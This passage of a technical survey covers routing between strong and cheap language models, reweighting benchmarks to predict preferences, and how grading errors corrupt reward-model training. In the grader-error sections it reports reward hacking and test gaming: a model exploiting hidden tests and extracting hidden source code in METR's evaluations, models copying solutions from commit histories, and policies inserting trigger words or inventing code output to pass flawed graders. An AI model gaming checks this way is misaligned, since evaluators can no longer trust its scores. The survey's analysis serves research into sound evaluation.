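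Reused ratings come next. People made the ratings, and the weights also reflect a judgement about teaching. Petukhova and Kochmar's synthetic pairs contain still more human judgement, because the list of qualities behind them came from the annotators who labelled the test pairs. The 69% that a reward model reached with synthetic pairs alone therefore still depends on human preferences.

Preferring the stronger model's response brings in less human judgment, but still a fair amount, because the label reflects every difference between the two models, including how well each learned from human feedback. Using a response to an altered request as the worse answer brings in even less, because the same model writes both responses and its habits largely cancel out. The main judgment left is that an answer to the wrong question is worse.

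Training on raw text relies least on human preferences, at least when the reward model starts from a language model that was not trained on human feedback. Fan and colleagues' Llama-based reward models meet that condition, apart from the selection of better web pages. Their strongest reward model does not, because it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to give responses that people like.

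## Can benchmark results show which model people would prefer?

Benchmark results can often predict which of two models people will prefer overall, but the more accurate methods also learned from some human or simulated preferences. Such predictions could supply labels for a reward model. Geng and colleagues always labelled the stronger model's response as better, but a model that is better on average still loses on some prompts. A finer-grained method would predict the winner for each prompt.

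A router predicts which of two models people would prefer before either has answered. It estimates whether a strong, expensive model would beat a cheap one on a query, and sends the query to the cheap one if the difference is likely to be small. Unlike a reward model, which scores a finished response, a router uses only the query.

### Adding benchmark labels to human votes

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, which cost about a hundredth as much per token. For a query $x$, a strong model $M_s$ and a weak model $M_w$, the router estimates

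$$P(M_s \text{ wins}\mid x)=\sigma\big(\delta(M_s,x)-\delta(M_w,x)\big)$$

where $\delta(M,x)$ is a learned score for how well model $M$ is likely to answer $x$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with models in place of responses. The router picks the strong model if the probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$, so raising $\alpha$ saves money by sending more queries to the weak one.

The training labels were votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. About 65,000 usable votes covered 64 models, and the average pair of models appeared in less than 0.1% of the comparisons. Ong and colleagues therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by their Arena scores. They treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak, and kept only the query and the winner of each vote.

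The votes were still sparse, so they tried adding two other sources of comparisons, each separately. For about 1,500 MMLU questions, they checked both models' answers against the answer key. A question produces a winner only if one model is right and the other is wrong. They also had GPT-4 compare about 120,000 pairs of answers to open-ended queries, which cost about $700 in total.

Each router was judged by how much of the quality gap between the two models it recovered. If the weak model scores 70 and the strong one 80, a router that scores 76 recovers 0.6 of the gap. The table gives the average fraction recovered across ten limits on the share of queries sent to GPT-4. Choosing between the models at random gives an average of about 0.50.

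| Router | MT-Bench, votes only | MT-Bench, with judge labels | MMLU, votes only | MMLU, with answer-key labels | GSM8K, votes only | GSM8K, with judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Classifier built on Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
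| Ranking weighted by similar queries | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Matrix factorisation calculates $\delta$ from lists of numbers that represent the model and the query. The last router ranks the models separately for each query, giving more weight to votes on similar queries.

On MMLU, routers trained only on votes did about as well as chance. Adding answer-key labels, which made up less than 2% of the training data, improved all four routers. The matrix-factorisation router had needed to send 45% of the questions to GPT-4 to recover half of GPT-4's lead over the weaker model. With the added labels it needed to send 35%, compared with 50% for random choice.

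However, these labels came from the same benchmark as the test. Ong and colleagues did not test whether the labels also helped on MT-Bench or GSM8K, where the gains came from GPT-4's judgements. A language model also scored the MT-Bench answers, so some of the large improvement there may reflect what such judges tend to score highly. The results support using benchmark labels to predict which model will answer similar questions correctly, but they don't show that the labels help predict human votes. As *RouteJudge* (2026) points out, tests of this kind measure whether a router picks the model with the best benchmark result, and users may want something else.

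The choice of models also affects how much a router can learn from a benchmark, because only questions on which the models differ are useful. *LLM Router* (2026) examined three groups of models, which differed on 35%, 62% and 86% of the questions.

### Routers that recognise the subject but not the difficulty

A router can do well on average by learning that GPT-4 is better at mathematics and code, without learning which problems are hard. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested for this with queries so simple that the weak model could answer them as well as the strong one could. They took the routers that Ong and colleagues had trained on votes and judge labels, and used GPT-4o as the strong model.

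The matrix-factorisation router sent GPT-4o all 50 one-step arithmetic problems, all 50 beginners' programming exercises, and 99.8% of 540 easy problems from the coding site LeetCode, but only 20% of MT-Bench's writing queries. Adding mathematical or coding keywords to queries about other subjects changed 98% of the routing decisions. Two commercial routers from Amazon sent their strong models only 7% to 32% of the easy coding problems, but 64% and 70% of the simple arithmetic.

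Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of MT-Bench mathematics problems sent to GPT-4o from 100% to zero, which suggests that the router gave them all similar probabilities. At the higher threshold, the router also sent more queries on other subjects, such as role play, to the weak model.

This may explain why Ong and colleagues' routers worked on other pairs of models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, without retraining. The rule "mathematics needs the stronger model" applies to many pairs. Ong and colleagues found that routers did better on benchmarks that resembled their training data. Kassem and colleagues did not see this pattern, although their simple queries resembled the training data more closely than MT-Bench did.

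Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data mostly favour the strong model on mathematics and code, and suggest adding simple examples. An easy benchmark could supply them cheaply, since both models would get most questions right and the ties would count against paying for the strong one. But correctness labels alone are unlikely to be enough. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that many reached almost the same accuracy, far below a perfect router's. On one benchmark the top 15 differed by only 0.23 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to routers learning each model's general ability instead of what a particular query requires. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) likewise found that several recent methods, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

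### Correcting for the difference between two kinds of label

Combining votes with benchmark labels treats them as measures of the same thing, which they may not be. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) compared a language-model judge with exact matching against the answer key and found that they diverged by 13 points on MMLU and 10.3 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The judge gave credit for good explanations, while exact matching counted only the final answer.

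Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, treat the two kinds of label as two measurement procedures and estimate the bias between them. Let $m(x)$ be the strong model's average advantage on query $x$ according to a trusted standard, such as an answer key or expert criteria, and let $\eta(x)$ be its average advantage according to preferences. The bias is

$$\Delta(x)=m(x)-\eta(x)$$

They add $\Delta(x)$ to each preference label and train the router on the corrected labels together with the trusted ones.

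Suppose the queries are about medicine doses, half for children and half for adults. The trusted labels show an average advantage of 0.1 for the strong model, but there are too few of them to separate the two groups. The many preference labels show an advantage of 0.7 for children and 0.3 for adults, an average of 0.5. They therefore overstate the advantage by an estimated 0.4, and subtracting this leaves 0.3 for children and −0.1 for adults. If the strong model is worth its price only when its advantage is above 0.2, the router should use it only for children's doses. The router would use it for both groups if it relied on the uncorrected preferences, and for neither if it relied on the trusted average.

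The correction works here because the bias is assumed to be the same for both groups. It helps when the bias is easier to learn than the advantage. If the bias varied as much as the advantage from one query to the next, there would be too few trusted labels to estimate it.

The method works even if no query has both kinds of label. The version that worked best first predicts each query's label, ignoring its source, and the probability that the label came from the trusted source. It then uses the prediction errors to estimate the bias. If trusted labels on some type of query are lower than predicted and preference labels are higher, the estimated bias for that type is negative. Statisticians use the same technique to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between patients. Here, the choice of measurement procedure takes the place of the treatment.

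Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the strong model and Gemma 3 12B as the cheap one. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 trusted labels, set aside 500 conversations for testing and gave the rest preference labels. The corrected routers did best when trusted labels were scarce. Simply combining the two kinds of labels gave little improvement, even with many trusted labels.

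GPT-5-mini, rather than people, produced both kinds of label in this experiment. It used the physicians' criteria for the trusted labels but not for the preferences. The test therefore shows that the method can correct a judge that lacks the criteria. Bias in votes from the public could be harder for the method to learn.

The method also corrects preferences towards the trusted standard, whereas predicting preferences requires the opposite correction. The formula is easy to reverse, since $\eta(x)=m(x)-\Delta(x)$, but estimating $\Delta$ still requires some preference labels. The answer key and the votes must also cover similar queries. If the answer key covers only multiple-choice questions and the votes only requests for advice, the bias can't be estimated from the data for either type.

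### Learning which benchmark questions matter

A benchmark normally gives every question the same weight. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, introduced BenchAlign, which learns weights that make the benchmark's ranking of models match a preference ranking. If $x_{i,k}$ is model $i$'s result on question $k$, usually 1 or 0, its weighted score is

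$$s_i=\sum_k w_k\,x_{i,k}$$

Training uses these weighted scores to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss over pairs of models. For example, if one model correctly answers two questions weighted 0.2 and 0.3, and another correctly answers only a third question weighted 0.9, the second model ranks higher despite having fewer correct answers.

Weights can also be negative, so a correct answer may lower a model's score. Gutierrez and colleagues allow this because some questions help identify models that people like less. The reweighted score predicts preference but no longer measures ability.

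They used about 4,400 models and 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. No collection of human votes covers that many models, so they ranked the models by preference using reward models, trained on human or GPT-4 ratings, to score each model's responses to a sixth benchmark. Each method learned only from smaller models, then ordered pairs of models with more than 70 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of pairs each method ordered correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

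| Simulated preference | Equal weights | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, according to ArmoRM | 54.2 | 67.5 | 77.8 |
| Helpfulness, according to a GPT-2 reward model | 48.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Honesty, according to ArmoRM | 55.9 | 69.4 | 77.4 |
| Verbosity, according to ArmoRM | 53.6 | 63.8 | 48.2 |

Weighting all questions equally did little better than guessing, so most of the useful information came from knowing which questions to count. That knowledge did not always apply to larger models. For verbosity, BenchAlign did worse than choosing one suitable task. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that reweighting works only if the benchmark already correlates at least somewhat positively with the preference.

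It also takes a lot of data, around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. A well-chosen group of as few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers found such groups by trying many and comparing the results. They also tried to pick a good group in advance, based on the models' families and generations, but failed.

### Predicting satisfaction with voice assistants

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) compared benchmark scores with people's ratings, but for only seven models. Each of 776 native English speakers in the United States talked to one voice assistant for ten minutes and rated it on a six-point scale. The benchmark had about 16,000 items across 40 tasks, and its unweighted scores correlated at 0.85 with average satisfaction.

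Two of the models had the same benchmark score, 0.575, but people rated GPT-4o-audio-preview 4.98 and Qwen3-Omni 4.21. They also rated a version of GPT-4o-mini above Qwen3-Omni, at 4.51, although its benchmark score was lower (0.498). Dissatisfied users complained most often about robotic speech (43%) and much less often about poor speech recognition (9%). Correctness still mattered, since overall satisfaction correlated more strongly with ratings of task effectiveness (0.78) than with ratings of naturalness (0.63).

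Gan and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts satisfaction from the results on selected items. With 100 items the correlation rose to 0.978, but in each round six of the seven predictions were for models used to fit the regression. In a fairer test, they fitted it on five models and predicted which of the remaining two models people preferred, for all 21 possible pairs. The regression was right 88% of the time, and the unweighted scores on the same items 83%. With the full benchmark, the regression ordered 18 pairs correctly and the unweighted scores 17. On 100 items chosen at random, the regression did worse than the unweighted scores (76% against 83%). The evidence that learned weights help is therefore weak, and it depends on how the items were chosen.

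Earlier evidence was even weaker. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared 160 benchmarks with people's ratings of four Llama 2 chat models and found that most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. But the models differed mainly in size, so almost anything that improves with size would correlate with the ratings too. Ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to draw out dishonest answers moved in the opposite direction to most benchmarks, so using those benchmarks to predict these ratings would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

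### A field with no human judgements at all

BenchAlign and the regression both need preference data to learn their weights. Even choosing the best single task for the comparison in the BenchAlign table required the preference ranking. Without human judgements, researchers can still use equal weights, but they cannot check how well those weights predict preference. Equal weights predicted it well for voice assistants but barely at all for simulated helpfulness. Researchers could also borrow weights from a neighbouring field, but this is risky because weights may fail even on larger models in the same field.

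A language-model judge could supply the missing ranking. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), a judge compared each model with one reference model, and the resulting rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.43 to 0.51 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. If there are no ties, this means the judge's rankings put about 71% to 76% of model pairs in the same order as the human ranking. Reweighting a benchmark to match such a judge would carry over the judge's errors.

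Collecting a small set of human ratings would be better. Gan and colleagues needed about 111 conversations per model, which is far less work than building a large preference dataset. That is enough to check roughly whether the benchmark ranks models as users do, but not to train a good reward model, because an overall ranking gives every pair of responses from the same two models the same label, whatever the prompt.

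The choice of raters also matters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) notes that an average ranking assumes that users want the same things. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis of 115 Arena voters by Garbacea and colleagues. The voters' individual rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 under Elo ratings. The large difference between the two methods suggests that the rankings are very noisy, so the voters may disagree less than the lower figure implies. Still, in a specialised field, it would be better to ask the people who will use the system than to rely on votes from the general public.

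## How do grading errors damage the reward model?

A grader can pass a bad response or fail a good one, and either mistake changes the preference pairs built from its grades. Random mistakes mostly waste training pairs and weaken the reward model's scores. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of response are worse, because the reward model learns to score that kind highly and more data will not correct it.

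### How graders go wrong

Some answer keys are wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training questions from BIRD, a collection that pairs questions about databases with the queries that answer them, and corrected 372 (62%). When the key is wrong, correct responses fail, and a response can pass only by repeating the key's mistake.

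Even when the stored answer is correct, the grader has to recognise equivalent answers written in another form. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) give the example of a stored answer $(6-e^2)/(6e^2)$ and a response of $1/e^2-1/6$, which are equal, but a grader that compares text rejects the response. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes an audit of widely used mathematics graders. Four grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers. One grader also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

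Program tests can be too strict or too weak. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name therefore fails. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of tests that are too weak, in which a patch to the data-analysis library pandas passed every test while ignoring one of a function's options.

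A response can also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, and grading against an answer key doesn't reveal the faulty method. This is common on multiple-choice questions. If a model can solve 30% of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it gets 47.5% right on average, and more than a third of its correct answers are guesses.

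Finally, a response can pass by exploiting the grader. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks. Some of its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR's estimate of a model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

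A developer who builds preference pairs has to make the same choice. Labelling exploits as passes trains the reward model to favour them, while labelling them as failures works only for the exploits that somebody detects. Discarding them removes data unevenly, and in METR's case it left no data for several informative long tasks. The developer also has to choose what counts as cheating. METR's definition includes strategies that the task disallows, so the same action could be legitimate under different instructions.

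### What audits have found

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description did not specify. One such problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematics library. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

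The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because a model often failed them. That is about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. A good average across the benchmark can also hide bad labels, since the flaws may be concentrated in the problems where a correct response is rarest and most valuable.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems rated almost impossible in its audit. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning referred to the release notes that introduced it. A response like this passes partly because the model has memorized details of the original software. A reward model trained on the result would learn to score that response above equally good fixes that use a different parameter name.

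At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers found 249 (34.1%). The engineers were also more likely to find tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which they considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% for the agents. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

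A model can still pass a broken task. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 percentage points of that, so these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They may have done so because the tests were weak, because they guessed unstated requirements correctly, or because they copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

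Expert-written mathematics problems can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of original, very difficult problems with answers that a program can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

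The audit by Zhang and colleagues is more directly relevant to reward models because it covers SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks meant for training. Two language models compared every check in the decisive tests with the task description. A check counted as too strict only if it rejected an AI agent's alternative fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had such a check. In a sample of 512 original tasks, tests rejected correct fixes for 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, but for only 20% of those it sometimes solved.

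The tests also passed many incorrect patches. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, at least 26% were incorrect, and the two language models did not both judge another 37% correct. If a developer used these patches as the better responses in preference pairs, at most 74% of those responses would be correct, and perhaps as few as 37%. These estimates rely on language models' judgements, most of which two human annotators confirmed in a small sample. Both annotators agreed that 33 of 45 flagged checks required something the task didn't specify. Of 15 apparent false passes, one annotator confirmed 10 and the other confirmed 12.

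### How wrong grades become wrong pairs

Suppose a grader passes 10% of incorrect responses and fails 10% of correct ones, with independent errors. If 30 out of 100 responses to a question are correct, the grader passes 27 of them and 7 of the 70 incorrect ones, so about 79% of the responses that pass are correct. Of the 66 that fail, 63 are incorrect, or 95%. If a random pass is paired with a random failure, both grades are right about 76% of the time, and the pair is ordered correctly. In 1% of pairs both grades are wrong and the order is reversed. The remaining 23% are ties, in which both responses are correct or both are incorrect.

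If only 5 in 100 responses are correct, the grader passes an average of 4.5 correct responses and 9.5 incorrect ones. Only 32% of the pairs are now right. Fewer than 1% are reversed, and nearly all the rest contain two incorrect responses.

More generally, let $c$ be the share of responses that are correct, $f$ the false-pass rate and $g$ the false-fail rate. Then

$$P(\text{right pair})=\frac{c(1-g)}{c(1-g)+(1-c)f}\times\frac{(1-c)(1-f)}{(1-c)(1-f)+cg}$$

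The table gives the percentage of right pairs for several combinations.

| Grader's errors | 5% of responses correct | 30% correct | 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false passes, 10% false fails | 32 | 76 | 32 |
| 1% false passes, 10% false fails | 82 | 93 | 34 |
| 10% false passes, 1% false fails | 34 | 81 | 82 |
| 1% false passes, 40% false fails | 74 | 82 | 12 |

When error rates are equal, very easy questions produce as many bad pairs as very hard ones. But most bad pairs on an easy question contain two correct responses, so the reward model at least learns to favour a correct one, while most on a hard question contain two incorrect responses, so it learns to favour an incorrect one.

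Graders also tend to make more mistakes on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a grader working without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. If 5% of responses are correct and 10% of incorrect ones pass, a false-fail rate of 49% lowers the share of right pairs to 21%.

False passes also create pairs where there should be none. If a model gets a question wrong in all eight attempts, a grader with a 10% false-pass rate will still produce at least one pair 57% of the time, and every such pair ranks one wrong answer above another.

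### Random and systematic errors

Random ties do limited damage. When two responses are both incorrect, either one is equally likely to pass by mistake, so the labels cancel out over many pairs. When one response is correct and the other is not, the grader puts them in the right order with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ and in the wrong order with probability $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. The difference measures the useful signal:

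$$(1-f)(1-g)-fg=1-f-g$$

When a correct answer is compared with an incorrect one, grading errors reduce the signal to 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. With both rates at 10%, this is 0.8, so the errors remove a fifth of the signal, however hard the question is. But hard questions produce so many ties that the reward model needs far more pairs to learn from the useful comparisons. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the same quantity governs how a policy learns when it trains directly on a noisy grader. In that analysis, learning slows as the quantity falls towards zero, and training collapses if it becomes negative.

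Researchers often simulate errors more simply, by reversing the labels on finished pairs. If the preferred response would win with probability $p$ and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are reversed at random, the recorded label favours it with probability

$$q=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

as *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) derives for its own reward model. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these labels learns $q$ instead of $p$. For $p=0.9$, the correct score gap is 2.2. Reversing 10% of labels makes $q$ equal to 0.82 and shrinks the gap to 1.5, while reversing 30% shrinks it to 0.66. The order remains correct as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so with enough data best-of-N selection would still choose the same response.

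Systematic grading errors do not cancel out. Suppose a test suite passes incorrect programs that hard-code the outputs of the examples in the question. When one of these programs is paired with an incorrect program that does not hard-code them, the label favours hard-coding. Only pairs in which a correct program beats a hard-coded one would contradict this, and the test suite never produces such pairs because it passes both programs. Collecting more data therefore strengthens the reward model's preference for hard-coding. On hard questions, where most pairs contain two incorrect responses, this preference may be a large part of what the model learns.

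### Reward models trained on noisy labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on human preference pairs with 0% to 50% of the labels reversed at random. The average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. For small gaps, the formula for $q$ predicts a halving at 25%.

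Accuracy revealed much less of the damage. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points.

Wu's label reversals had a larger effect when they were in the closest pairs. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of pairs if the errors were in the closest pairs, but on only 23% if they were in the clearest. Reversing half of all labels at random changed its preference on 44%. Real graders' errors may well be concentrated in close pairs, since a weak test is more likely to pass a program that almost works than one that is completely wrong.

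Wu also used the reward models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a clean reward model scored the choices. When a model had been trained with half the labels reversed, its choices were no better than random, although its own score for the chosen response kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Its scores were not random, since they correlated with response length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on clean labels.

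Other experiments suggest that reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench after a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones. Replacing half gave 75.7%, and replacing all of them gave 53.2%, close to chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, so 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless label. Reward models still improved with size along much the same curve, though the fit was looser, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

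All three experiments used artificial errors in preference data. Direct reinforcement learning gives better evidence about the mistakes of real graders, but the results may not apply to reward models. A policy produces new responses throughout training and can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses, whereas a reward model learns from a fixed set of labels.

### Policies trained directly on noisy graders

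Plesner and colleagues found that random errors can be almost harmless. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on short Python exercises and sometimes reversed every test result for a question's whole group of attempts. When they reversed 20% of groups, the final score was within one point of training without errors, although given the uncertainty the loss could be almost three points. Reversing results for separate attempts did more harm. At a 10% error rate, the policy's best score was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% without errors. When a language model predicted the test results instead, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter model and only 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, each in a single training run.

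Wrong answer keys lowered accuracy in Zhu and Kang's experiments. They replaced correct mathematics answers with mistakes that a language model had made. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Training on uncorrected database questions from BIRD gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers labelled wrong in one dataset were correct. Either the key omitted a valid answer or the grader failed to recognise one. The dataset came from some earlier research, which had reported that even completely wrong answers did little harm.

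*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used a model's own most common mistakes as wrong answers, but found results close to normal in most settings when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. At higher error rates, the results depended on the model and subject. Qwen tolerated 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science but got worse on graph problems at 50%. The two findings are easier to reconcile at low error rates, where a loss of one or two points may count as "close".

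*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic grading errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% generally slowed learning without changing the final result much. A grader that rejected correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

Systematic false passes were far more damaging. Gupta and Joshi report that when the grader accepted every response containing "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly sound calculations and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The initial error rate was a poor guide to the damage, because this could happen even when very few responses triggered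 the error at the start.

Zhang and colleagues studied real grading errors by training a 9-billion-parameter policy on either 512 original SWE-Gym tasks or 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. Averaged over three runs, the policy trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

Dropping the tasks the policy never solved gave no such gain, since they had provided almost no training signal. The harmful labels came from flawed tasks that the policy sometimes solved, which supplied a fifth of the groups it learned from. A developer who filters tasks by pass rate would therefore remove many flawed tasks but keep the ones that affect the reward model.

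Zhang and colleagues also added tests that caught a quarter of the false passes, but this did not detectably change the results. The remaining three-quarters may have hidden a benefit, or the incorrect patches may have had too little in common for the policy to learn a trick from them.

### Which remedies help

Stricter tests help most on hard questions. According to the table of pair errors, when only 5% of responses are correct, reducing false passes from 10% to 1% raises the share of right pairs from 32% to 74%, even if the grader then fails 40% of correct responses. On easy questions, the same change would sharply lower that share. A developer can therefore use strict tests on hard questions, where few responses pass, but needs to check failures more carefully on easy ones, where few responses fail.

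Writing better tests is difficult, though. Filters like the one in *AceCoder* depend on a stronger model's program being correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of repair tests written by language models wrongly rejected the reference solution.

When a test is too strict, it may be better to change the task description. Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements without giving away the solution. They accepted only 184 of 588 attempted repairs, but on the repaired tasks the model passed about two more of its eight attempts. This remedy suits reward models particularly well because their only inputs are the prompt and the response. A reward model has no sound basis for predicting that one correct fix passes and another fails unless the prompt includes the requirement that distinguishes them.

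Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose 5% of responses are correct, two graders each have a 10% error rate, and a developer pairs only responses that both pass with responses that both fail. If the graders' errors are independent, the share of pairs that correctly rank a right answer above a wrong one rises from 32% with one grader to 81% with two. If half of each grader's errors coincide with the other's, the share rises only to 47%. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine leading language-model judges overlapped so much that the judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

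Combining graders that err in opposite directions is better than using one alone. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based grader passed no incorrect answers but failed 10.4% of correct ones, while a language-model grader passed 33.6% of incorrect answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones. A developer could build preference pairs by taking the better response from those the rule-based grader passes and the worse response from those both graders fail. If 95% of responses are correct and the graders' errors are independent, the share of pairs that rank a correct answer above an incorrect one would rise from 34% with the rule-based grader alone to 67% with both.

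Requiring a wide margin between pass rates protects against scattered errors in tests. *X-Coder* (2026) reports an error rate of 5.27% per test in its automatically generated tests, and notes that such an error changes a pass rate but doesn't necessarily reverse a label. At that rate, a suite of 16 tests would contain slightly less than one wrong test on average. One test changes the pass rate by about 6 points, far less than the 40-point margin that *AceCoder* and *VERIRL* require. The margin also excludes close pairs, where Wu found errors to be most harmful. It doesn't help when all the tests share a mistaken interpretation of the question, and it can't be applied when an answer key only marks answers right or wrong.

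Developers can also add a margin to the training loss, so that clearly different responses must get clearly different scores. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for this because the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is sensitive to noisy data and ignores how much two responses differ.

A noise-aware loss allows for the possibility that a label is reversed. The simplest version uses the formula for $q$ in place of the Bradley–Terry probability:

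$$\ell=-\log\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

If the reward model scores the response labeled worse 5 points higher than the other, the ordinary loss is about 5.0, while the corrected loss with $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 2.25. More importantly, the correction cuts the pair's influence on the next update to about a twentieth. Training therefore largely ignores labels that strongly contradict what the model has already learned. This helps if the label is wrong, but it also makes it harder for a correct label to fix a mistake in the model. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* uses a variant of this loss and estimates $\varepsilon$ from comparisons kept out of training. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different error rates for the two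 possible labels are equivalent to a single rate, so the developer needs to allow for only one.

These corrections fit benchmark labels poorly. They assume that every pair has a better response and that some labels are reversed, but independent grading errors mostly produce ties, which have no correct label to recover. They also assume that errors are random. In direct reinforcement learning, the reward corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* improved results with artificial and real errors. But when Zhu and Kang made half the answers wrong in ways that depended on the question, one of these corrections and four other improved training methods did no better than ordinary GRPO. All of them remained more than three points below training on correct answers.

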